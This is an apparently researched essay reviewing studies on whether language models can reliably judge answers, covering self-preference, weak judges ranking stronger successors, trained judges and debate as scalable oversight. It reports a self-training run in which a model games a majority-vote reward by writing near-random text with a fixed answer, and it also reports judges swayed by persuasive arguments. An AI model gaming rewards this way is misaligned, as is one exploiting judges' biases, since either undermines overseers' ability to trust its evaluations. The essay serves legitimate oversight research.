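When no match or test can show which candidate is better, selection depends on a judge. If language models can recognize good answers more reliably than they can write them, a model should be able to improve on its typical work by choosing among its attempts. Researchers can test this by having a model answer questions with known answers many times each and judge its attempts, then checking whether the ones it prefers are better than its average attempt.

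### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the quantity these experiments measure. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of model *f*'s answers. A judge *g* then reweights the answers, for example by discarding those it rates below some threshold, and *J*(*f* | *g*) is the average score after reweighting. The generation-verification gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* | *g*) − *J*(*f*).

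If *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap is what the model gains by selecting among its own answers. *g* is a judge, not a verifier, despite the name.

Suppose a model is right on 40% of single tries and 55% of the time when it picks among its own samples. The gap is 15 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement, here 15/60, or 25%. (They do this question by question and then average, so the relative gap generally can't be worked out from the overall percentages.)

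A mediocre judge is enough for a 15-point gap. If all questions are equally hard and 40 of every 100 answers are right, a judge that passes 22 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones leaves a set in which 55% are right. This judge rejects almost half of the right answers, but that does little harm when more samples are easy to generate. A judge that passed the same share of right and wrong answers would have a gap of zero, and one that passed a larger share of the wrong ones would make the results worse.

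### Model size, trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues measured the gap in the Qwen, Llama and Yi model families, using base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. For the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a judge that reasoned briefly before a yes/no verdict gave these results:

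| Parameters (billions) | Right on one try | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | −0.02 | −0.03% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.6 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.4 | 8.2% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 4.1 | 14.1% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.8 | 7.8% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 3.1 | 15.3% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 3.6 | 21.8% |

The absolute gap shows no clear trend with model size, partly because a better model has fewer mistakes left to remove. The relative gap mostly grows with training compute. Song and colleagues describe this growth as steady, at least under some judging methods, but their figures include exceptions such as the 14-billion-parameter model. The trend also did not appear reliably in models trained to follow instructions. The paper's claim that small models can't improve themselves is too strong, since the smallest Qwen-2 model gained more than four points under one judging method.

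The gap between judging and producing nearly vanished on trivia. Qwen-2 72B correctly answered 41% of the Natural Questions set, and selecting among its own answers changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can't recognize a correct answer if it never learned the fact.

The Sudoku result is more surprising, because a Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, most models gained nothing, though Qwen-2 72B went from 9% to 26%. Checking a grid takes few steps, but a model must carry them out without error, and the smaller models apparently couldn't. A given language model may therefore be unable to check an answer that a short program could check.

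These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which the gap appeared are out of date. The difference between tasks has held up better, although newer work complicates the result on facts.

### Facts that a model can confirm but not recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. When training replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both.

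Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about half the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Given one correct score and one wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

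This seems to contradict the trivia result, but the two experiments used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, including a correct one. Song and colleagues had the model judge its own answers, and a model's wrong answers are usually ones it already finds plausible. GPT-5.4 may easily reject a score that a researcher altered and still accept the wrong score it would have given itself. The newer study thus shows that models can recognize facts they can't recall, which matters if someone else proposes the answer. It doesn't show that they can catch their own mistakes. (The models and judging methods also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

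### Comparing the two accuracies

Other researchers compare how often a model answers correctly with how often it judges answers correctly. Early results showed no consistent advantage for judging. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that four models were worse at evaluating trivia answers than at answering. *Self-[In]Correct* (2024) found that models were not consistently better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them.

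*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gave two models a passage containing the answer to each question, to remove differences in background knowledge. Each model answered the question, then judged its own answer. On three of four test sets, the models were more accurate at answering than at judging. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. When judging, the models put three to five times less attention (a measurable weight inside the model) on the passage than when answering, and very little on the answer they were judging. This suggests that they didn't check the answer against the passage, even though it contained the information they needed.

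Whether models judge better than they produce can also depend on the task. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß tested whether models understand what is appropriate to say in context, and found that many were substantially better at judging appropriate language than at producing it.

A model can judge less accurately than it answers and still benefit from selection. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 equally hard questions correctly, then passes 81 of its 90 right answers and 4 of its 10 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for its answers, yet 81 of the 85 answers it passes, or 95%, are right. A model can also judge more accurately than it answers without being useful for selection. If it answers 40% of questions correctly, it could score 60% as a judge by rejecting every answer. Self-improvement depends on whether the judge passes a larger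 share of right answers than of wrong ones, and comparing the two accuracies doesn't settle that.

JudgeBench, a test set from 2024, avoids this problem by pairing a right and a wrong answer from the same model to a hard question about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. A judge that guesses scores 50%, and GPT-4o did only slightly better when the test set came out. That result is too old to be good evidence about current judges, but it showed that a model could write fluent answers to hard questions and be almost unable to tell which were right.

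### Does skill at answering carry over to judging?

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and judge the answers of three generally weaker models. Models that answered better were usually better judges overall, but this could just mean that some models are better at everything. So Lin and colleagues also looked at individual questions, and found a weak correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and correctly judging another model's answer to it, after accounting for whether that other answer was right.

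The adjustment was necessary because the judges accepted too many answers. On average, each judge's acceptance rate was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were correct. A judge that accepts too many answers still does well on easy questions, where most answers are correct. It can usually answer those questions itself too, so knowing the answer seems to help it judge more than it really does.

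Lin and colleagues then had each judge write its own answer first and use it as a reference. This raised the correlation by 0.35 on average, which makes it easier to pick a judge by its test scores but doesn't show that the judges judged better. Relying this closely on its own answers could make a judge worse at choosing successors, as in the ten-question example.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) proposes a related measure of whether a model applies a concept in the same way when it writes and when it judges. Here too, consistency has a drawback, because a model that misunderstands a concept in the same way in both roles will approve its own mistakes.

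### Self-preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or answers like them, is easy to detect but hard to interpret. If a strong model picks its own answer over a weak model's 80% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Earlier studies mostly used conversation and summaries, where nobody could say for certain which answer was better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks, all with known answers or tests. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair twice, in both orders, and if it picked a different winner each time, Chen and colleagues counted a tie. They measured self-preference in three ways:

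- How often does the judge pick its own answer, over all questions?
- When only one of the two answers is right and the judge picks its own, how often is its own the right one? This is the legitimate share.
- When the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right, how often does it still pick its own? This is harmful self-preference.

Most self-preference in the strong models was legitimate. The legitimate share was about 97% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mathematics problems, and between 81% and 89% on the other two tasks. Models that answered better also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task.

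But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it picked its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. Stronger models tended to do this more often. Both findings can be true because a strong model compared mostly with weaker ones is rarely the one that is wrong.

A better successor would change those proportions. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 1,000 questions that exactly one of them gets right. Ignoring ties, it picks its own answer 99% of the time when its own is right and 85% of the time when the other model's is right.

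| Other model | Judge alone is right | Other model alone is right | Judge picks itself | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | 960 | 40 | 984 times | 96% |
| Better | 400 | 600 | 906 times | 49% |

About 97% of the judge's self-preference is legitimate when it is compared with the weaker model. When compared with the better model, the same judge prefers itself nine times out of ten and would reject the successor. This is not a prediction, since the two rates might well change with a stronger opponent, but it shows why a high legitimate share offers little reassurance: the share depends on the opponent as well as the judge.

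Harmful self-preference may also come from a false belief rather than favouritism. A model that believes a wrong answer has reason to choose it, whoever wrote it. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher could give the judge the same wrong answer written by another model. If the judge chose it just as often, the false belief would be the cause, and hiding who wrote the answer wouldn't help.

On open-ended tasks, researchers can't calculate how much of a judge's preference for its own work is legitimate, but they can compare judges. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, used GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both as writers and as judges. On the study's adjusted scale, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own texts over those of other model families by 0.45, and texts by two related GPT models by 0.52, a difference well within the margin of error. The study also calculated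 scores that excluded each judge's ratings of its own texts. The similarity between the two figures is mildly encouraging for self-improvement, where the current system and its successor are usually relatives, because a judge that favours its whole family may still be fairly even-handed within it. Such a judge would be a poor choice for comparing a relative with a candidate from another developer.

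### Spending more computation on checking

Judges that give quick verdicts may do better if they reason for longer. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges wrote out a long chain of reasoning before deciding. This fits Bandyopadhyay's finding that judges barely read the material they are given, since some of their errors may come from too little effort.

Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning made no meaningful difference to how accurately GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 confirmed or recalled facts. A model can use extra reasoning to rework a calculation, but not to work out the score of a game it has no memory of. The extra reasoning did make the GPT models more willing to accept statements in general, including false ones, and the Gemini models less biased towards accepting them.

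Another option is to combine different checks. Song and colleagues kept an answer only if it passed three judging methods, all run by the same model. For Qwen-2 72B on school mathematics, each method alone produced a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and the three together produced a gap of 3.7. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained nothing from the combination. Weaver, a 2025 method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines the scores of many imperfect judges and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate.

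Asking one judge the same question repeatedly adds little here too, since Song and colleagues found that a large model's verdict on the same answer usually barely changed over 64 tries. They also tried knockout tournaments, in which the model compared its answers in pairs and the winners advanced. Gains generally shrank from round to round, because the surviving wrong answers were increasingly ones the judge couldn't recognize as wrong.

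### A model's own answers stay within its range

Even a large gap on a model's own answers doesn't show that it can rank models that are better than it is. Suppose a model answers each of 70 questions correctly on at least some tries, but never answers another 30 correctly, however many times it tries. Perfect selection among its own samples would bring it to 70%. On the other 30 questions every sample is wrong, so the gap is zero however well the model judges.

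Suppose two successors both answer the first 70 questions correctly. One also answers 25 of the remaining 30, and the other answers 5. They differ only on those 30 questions, where the gap experiment had nothing to measure. The judge might recognize the better successor's answers as correct, or it might mark them wrong because they conflict with its own. It is just as uncertain whether the judge would accept a stronger model's wrong answers. Song and colleagues found that a given judge's gap shrinks as the model it judges becomes more capable.

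A gap between judging and producing might still extend a model's range indirectly. If developers train the model on the answers it selects, its typical answer should approach the best it could previously find, and the improved model might then find answers it couldn't before. Song and colleagues tried this with four Qwen-1.5 models. On school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, at about the same rate for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the one ten times larger. Part of the smaller models' improvement came from learning the required answer format.

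Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model for much longer, using its own majority vote as the judge. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and training rewarded every solution that reached the most common answer. At its peak, the model's score on competition problems it hadn't trained on was about twice its score before training. With two of three training sets, its peak roughly matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

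With the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept producing gradual gains. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned close to the maximum reward because the reward depended only on agreement. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping at the peak, which a developer can find with a small set of problems with known answers. This works, but it relies on answers from outside the model to decide when the model's own judgment has stopped being useful.

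The model's range also shrank in Song and colleagues' experiment, well before any such collapse. After each round, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely than before to find a right answer in a few tries, but less likely to find one in many. It was settling on wrong answers it had judged right and losing rare right ones. Using the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge didn't prevent this. The loss disappeared when the researchers selected answers by checking them against the true solutions instead.

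## Can a weaker model rank stronger ones?

A model choosing a successor may have to judge answers it could not have written, which doesn't happen when it judges its own attempts. Researchers can test whether it is able to do this directly, by showing a weak judge the work of stronger models whose ability they have already measured. Two such tests from 2026 suggest opposite conclusions.

### Small models judging email labels

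Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the first test in *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*. Several of them work at Sublime Security, a company whose AI agent screens customers' email. Customers mostly send corrections after a serious mistake, so the company has few correct labels to test against. A model that could judge whether a change had improved the agent would be useful.

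Three small models served as judges. Each read an email and two proposed labels (phishing, spam or benign), its own and one from a larger model in the same family, and chose one as more accurate. The researchers showed every pair twice, once in each order, and counted a verdict as decisive only if the judge chose the same label both times.

| Judge | Changed its verdict with the order | Chose its own label | Was right |
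|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7% | 95% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen-7B | 18% | 52% | 26% |
| All three | 15% | 78% | 25% |

The last two columns include only decisive verdicts, and the last also leaves out emails that both models got wrong. A judge choosing at random between a right and a wrong label would be right half the time, so 25% is much worse than guessing.

Luthra and colleagues attribute this to self-preference. I think "self-preference" makes it sound more mysterious than it is.

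Given only a label without reasons, the judge can do little except classify the email again and choose the label that matches its own. When the two labels differed, the larger model was right far more often, so a judge that kept its own label would usually be wrong. Dorner and colleagues analysed this situation, in which a judge marks candidates against its own answers.

Qwen-7B needs another explanation. It chose the two labels about equally often, which should have made it right about half the time if its choices were random, yet it was right only 26% of the time. It may have favoured a particular label, such as phishing, whichever model proposed it. (The two percentages cover different sets of verdicts, so emails that both models got wrong may account for part of the discrepancy.)

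A second experiment is closer to self-improvement. Each judge compared a copy of itself with the same model inside a learning harness, which is software that stores past corrections and shows the model the relevant ones when a similar email arrives. The judges were right in 48% of decisive verdicts, about the same as guessing, but this figure mostly reflects one small model, Qwen-7B. GPT-4.1 nano changed its verdict with the order 96% of the time and Gemini 74% of the time, so they gave few decisive verdicts. Qwen-7B never changed its verdict, and the percentages imply that it supplied more than four fifths of the decisive ones. It was right in 56% of its own.

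These are small, older models doing one task with three possible labels. The judges also didn't see labels from a weaker model. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether the judges respond to the other model's ability at all, because a judge that sticks to its own label would reject labels from weaker and stronger models equally.

Luthra and colleagues recommend using a stronger model as the reference instead. In three security tasks, they gave small models up to 20 corrections from a larger model and measured how much each harness helped. Harnesses that brought the small model closer to the larger model's labels also tended to bring it closer to the correct labels. The relationship was weakest where the larger model had the smallest advantage.

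A developer whose best model is already the strongest available can't use this method on it. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the developer test the harness on smaller models and expect similar gains when people correct the strongest one. The developer would then be checking a method of improvement at a level where people know the answers and trusting it at a higher level. Luthra and colleagues haven't tested whether the gains carry over.

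### Comparing correct solutions from newer models

The more encouraging result comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations. Once the leading models solve nearly every item in a test, their scores no longer show which model is better. The researchers asked whether they could still tell from how the models solve the items.

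They grouped models by the half-year of their release, usually eight to a group, and used judges from one half-year to assess models from the next. For each field, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took the three most capable models from the earlier half-year. Items that all three solved counted as easy, and the rest as hard.
2. They measured every model's ability on the hard items with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of items together.
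3. They gave the judge, one of those three models, an easy item with two correct solutions from different models. They told it that one of the models was more capable and asked which.
4. They converted the judge's preferences into an estimate of each newer model's ability and compared it with the ability measured on the hard items.

The judge saw each model's full working, including its reasoning and any use of software tools. It never saw the hard items.

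Step 4 relies on the earlier models, called reference models, whose abilities the researchers already know. The judge compares these models with one another, which shows how strongly its preferences respond to real differences. If the judge prefers model 1 to model 2 in a share *p* of comparisons, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their abilities, the method assumes that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k*(θ₁ − θ₂).

Here *k* is the judge's sensitivity, estimated from the reference models. If the judge prefers a newer model to a reference model 73% of the time, the left-hand side is about 1. The newer model is then about one unit more capable if *k* is 1, or about two units if *k* is 0.5. If *k* is zero or negative on a benchmark, the judge's preferences there are useless or backwards, so the researchers leave that benchmark out.

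This calibration is an external check that lets a developer distinguish a judge that is right 55% of the time from one that is right 45% of the time, at least on the reference models, before relying on either.

The judges' ability estimates for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 had an average squared error of 0.26. A baseline that gave every newer model the average ability of the reference models had an error of 1.37. These correspond to typical misses of about 0.5 and 1.2 on the ability scale, where GPT-4 from 2023 is at about −0.9 in science and Kimi K2.6 from early 2026 is at about 1.8. The judges did best in coding (0.14 against 2.14 for the baseline) and cybersecurity (0.26 against 1.39). Their improvements over the baseline in science and mathematics were not statistically clear.

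The error also didn't grow with the newer models' capability lead over the strongest reference model, which is evidence against a fixed limit just above the judge's own level. But the leads were modest. By the study's overall ability estimates, no newer model was a full unit ahead of the strongest reference model in its field.

The baseline is also easy to beat because newer models are usually better. Assuming some progress would have been enough, but the researchers didn't test that assumption as a rival method. In coding, the judges did beat the baseline on all six closed-source models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning hidden.

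Estimating ability is also easier than choosing between close candidates. For coding in early 2026, the judge's squared error was 0.11, so its estimates were typically off by about a third of a unit. The two most capable newer models in the main test, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, were about 0.2 units apart. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the judge's estimates would put two such models in the right order only about two thirds of the time. Errors that affect both models equally would cancel out, so the real figure could be higher. The measured abilities are also too uncertain to be sure which of the two models is better.

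### What the judges respond to

One example from the study shows how a judge can be right for a poor reason. Two models correctly answered a physics question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled the standard result, while the stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first, and praised its rigour. But it missed a mistake in the derivation, which gave the sum of two squares as 1 and then concluded that the two numbers were +1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2.

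A judge's preference for written-out derivations can be informative when nobody is trying to exploit it, because more capable models may well write more of them. In self-improvement, a selector with this preference would favour candidates that write impressive derivations, whether or not they are more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests judges on models that nobody had selected for scoring well with those judges.

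The reasoning contained much of the useful information. Removing it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The science figure is worse than the baseline's 0.65. Simple features such as length and writing style predicted ability much worse than the judges did, so the judges were using more than those features.

Comparing two solutions also worked better than scoring them one at a time. When the judge in the physics example rated each solution separately from 1 to 10, it gave both a 6. Across all fields, separate ratings had an error of 1.01.

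The judges did worse when the easy items were easier. In the main test, an item counted as easy if the three strongest reference models solved it, even if weaker ones failed. When only items that every model had solved counted as easy, the judges' error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. In science, their error was slightly larger than the baseline's.

### Why the two tests disagree

| | Email labels | Correct solutions |
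|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | Two labels without reasons | Full working |
| Do the answers conflict? | Yes | No, both are correct |
| Can the judge solve the item? | Often not | Yes |
| Is the judge's own work involved? | In every comparison | Only when the judge is the reference model |
| Does anything correct the judge? | No | Known abilities of the reference models |
| What do the researchers measure? | Whether each verdict is right | The estimated ability of a whole system |

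The most important difference is probably that the answers conflict in the email test and agree in the second test. A judge with a false belief about an email will reject the stronger model's correct label. In the second test, the judge has already solved the item and both solutions agree with its answer, so it doesn't have to recognize a correct answer it couldn't have found, and its false beliefs are much less likely to mislead it.

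The second test therefore shows that weak judges can sometimes infer how a model will do on hard items from how it handles easy ones, not that they can recognize work beyond their own level. A chess teacher might similarly watch two pupils solve a simple puzzle and guess which would do better in a tournament. The inference works if style on easy items predicts success on hard ones in the same way for newer models as for the reference models.

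Judges benefit from seeing the full reasoning, since they make more errors without it. Calibration also helps, because researchers then know how much weight to give a judge's preferences. But it would not easily correct the judges' verdicts in the email test. A developer who knew that a judge was right only 25% of the time could reverse its verdicts and be right 75% of the time, but only while the other model was better. If the other model were worse, the reversed verdicts would probably still favor it.

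Self-preference may matter less than the first test suggests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports the same results with and without the comparisons in which a judge assessed its own work. But each judge was only one of seven or eight reference models, so those comparisons could have only a small effect on the estimates.

Judging whole systems instead of single answers doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the errors in the email test consistently favoured the judge's own labels. A majority vote over thousands of emails would almost certainly rank the weaker model first.

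### The first reasoning models

In early 2025, the calibrated method failed badly in mathematics. The newer models included three ordinary models and five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judge and the reference models dated from late 2024, and none of the reference models was a reasoning model. The method's squared error was 0.24 for the ordinary models and 6.20 for the reasoning models.

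The judge underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The most capable of them was at about 0.8 on the ability scale, and the strongest model from late 2024 was at about −0.7. The judge therefore apparently ranked every reasoning model below the late-2024 model, even though they were all more capable. A selector that relied on the judge would have rejected all five and missed one of the largest improvements of the period.

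The reasoning models also led the strongest reference model by 0.8 to 1.5 units, compared with at most 0.2 for the ordinary ones, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a new kind of model from that of a large lead. But the new kind of model seems the better explanation, because two of the reasoning models led by only about 0.8 units, and judges could handle leads of that size in mathematics half a year later, when the reference models included reasoning models.

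Reasoning models often backtrack and correct themselves at length, which the judge may have treated as a sign of weakness. But hiding the reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37, and that reduction was not statistically clear. The failure was specific to mathematics. In science, where a different model was the judge, the error for the same half-year was 0.65, compared with 1.16 for the baseline.

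Calibration did not reveal the problem because it could test the judge only on existing models. Over ten tests in science and mathematics going back to early 2024, the judges failed to beat the baseline four times. In two of those cases, their error matched the baseline's to two decimal places. The method produces that result when a judge's preferences prove uninformative and it uses the average of the reference models instead, so calibration may have worked as intended in those two cases. In early 2025, the judge's preferences did track ability among the reference models but led to wrong conclusions about the new ones.

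Error also grows with the time between the reference models and the models being judged. In science, the average error was 0.14 for models one half-year away and 0.59 for models two half-years away. It made no clear difference whether the judged models were older or newer, so it seems to be a larger problem that models are unfamiliar than that they are better. With reference models and a judge from 2023, the error for early 2026 models was 10.39.

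Collecting more verdicts doesn't reliably improve the estimates. In mathematics in early 2026, they got worse with more items, as happens when a judge's errors are systematic.

### How trained judges age

Developers can also train a judge on solutions labeled right or wrong. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges evaluate solutions from stronger models. They trained three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to choose between a right and a wrong solution to olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained one version of each judge on solutions from models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and another on solutions from models that solved 42–50%.

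A judge got credit only if it chose the right solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Judges trained on the weaker models' solutions scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models'. Training on the stronger models' solutions instead raised scores on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. An earlier version of the study, *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, by Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), gives the raw scores. With one training method, for example, the largest judge scored 71.4% on the weaker models' solutions and 65.2% on the stronger models'. Training on the stronger models' solutions raised the 65.2% to 71.1%.

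The same judges scored about 3 to 5 points lower on the stronger models' solutions even before any training, so outdated training doesn't explain all of this loss. But those solutions aren't inherently harder to judge, because in eight of nine cases a judge trained on them did better on them than on the weaker models' solutions.

The results offer some support for the view that good work is easier to recognize than to produce. Ministral-8B solved only 26% of the problems itself, but after training on weaker models' solutions, it chose the right solution in up to 55% of the stronger models' pairs, regardless of the order in which the two solutions appeared. Before training, it scored 29%, barely better than guessing, so its ability to judge stronger models depended on tens of thousands of examples with known answers.

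The loss from one generation of models to the next is much milder than the reversal in the email test, and a developer can repair some of it. For two of the three judges, a short period of further training on the stronger models' solutions worked almost as well as training a new judge on them. This training still requires someone to know which of those solutions are right. Judges also did worse, by as much as 10 points, on problems that had not appeared in their training, which matters if better systems take on new kinds of problem.

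This is a test of choosing answers, since both solutions in a pair came from the same model. Singh and colleagues paired solutions this way so that the judges would learn to assess the reasoning rather than one model's style. It also means the results could not show whether a judge tends to favour one model over another.

### High correlation, poor choices

Comparing a judge's scores with known scores for many answers can mislead developers about how well it picks the best answer, as Landesberg (2026) shows in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which many developers would consider acceptable. Yet choosing the answer with the highest score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices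 would have brought over random ones.

Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, since some prompts are easy enough that every answer is good. A judge that scored every answer to an easy prompt 90 and every answer to a hard prompt 40 could have a high overall correlation with the reference without distinguishing two answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, GPT-5's correlation with the reference was only 0.27, and it gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs.

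A developer comparing a successor with the current system normally gives both the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out and only the differences between their answers to each question count. A judge's overall correlation would therefore not show how well it can tell which of two answers to the same question is better.

Even a weak signal within prompts may be enough to rank two systems. If ties count as half right, GPT-5 agreed with the reference on about 55% of pairs. The judge in the earlier example had the same rate, and it nearly always ranked two systems correctly after 1,000 questions. But that judge's errors were independent and favoured neither system, and Landesberg's results don't establish whether the same is true of GPT-5's errors.

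When GPT-5 was asked to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates both figures. Landesberg warns that the gains were less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers. The experiment doesn't test a weak judge, because GPT-5 is more capable than the models that wrote these answers. But the same mistake in checking could make a weak judge look better than it is.

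### Several judges and no known answers

When the correct answers are unknown, a developer can have several judges evaluate the candidates, then try to work out both the ranking and the judges' reliability from their verdicts. Vossler and colleagues prove that this can work, but their proof assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every candidate.

The experiments above suggest that this condition is hard to meet when candidates are improving. The judges in Singh and colleagues' study had different error rates for weaker and stronger models, and the judge from late 2024 rated ordinary models accurately but badly underrated reasoning models. If several judges misjudge a new kind of model in the same way, they will agree, and a method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will rate them as more reliable. Peer prediction, which scores judges by comparing their reports, faces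 the same problem.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* includes a small test of combining judges, although its judges were calibrated. Averaging three judges' estimates was generally no better than using the judge that had done best on the reference models. In the method's worst case, mathematics in early 2025, averaging reduced the error for all eight newer models from 3.97 to 2.75. The baseline's error was 3.41, so averaging made the method slightly useful there, but most of the error remained.

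### Open-ended work

None of these experiments tests whether a weaker judge can rank stronger models on open-ended tasks. The email test had correct labels, and the other tests of weak judges used mathematics, science, coding or cybersecurity problems with known answers or automatic checks. Landesberg's prompts include open-ended requests, but the judge was the stronger model.

Judges' preferences in one field carry some information about models' ability in another. Preferences on coding and cybersecurity solutions predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as preferences on science and mathematics solutions did. But preferences on mathematics solutions predicted coding ability with an error of 2.52, worse than the baseline. Even the successful transfers used the reference models' measured abilities in the field being predicted. This is a problem for developers who want to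 calibrate a judge on tasks with known answers and then use it on open-ended ones, because research taste and creative writing have no agreed measure of ability.

A self-improving system would also have to renew its reference models. After it accepts a successor, that successor can serve as a reference for the next round only if something other than the judge measures its ability. A developer can do this in a field that has hard problems with known answers. In an open-ended field, the successor's position on the scale would be the judge's own estimate, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the next judge's calibration.

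## Can weak judges be helped to see further?

Christiano points out that confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. Debate uses this to help weak judges without giving them the correct answers. In peer prediction, by contrast, the weak model never has to decide which answer is better.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two equally capable AI systems to win debates in front of a weaker judge. The systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and the judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. When one system makes a false claim, its opponent attacks the weakest step in the argument. If the first system defends that step with another false claim, the opponent attacks that one too, until the dispute comes down to a point simple enough for the judge to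 check. The judge could then settle questions far beyond its own ability, as long as the debaters can break them down into such points.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version in which the judge reads the whole debate. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

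Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In consultancy, human judges were right 78% of the time and language-model judges 54%. They then made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate. The difference matters for self-improvement because selection by a judge can favour persuasive candidates.

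However, the debaters' advantage in this experiment was access to the story, not greater ability. Khan and colleagues note that without the check on quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. The judges depended on the small amount of external ground truth that the check supplied.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy. But on text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after reading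 a debate.

Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it believed, as a candidate presenting its own work would. Without an opponent, the stronger model convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

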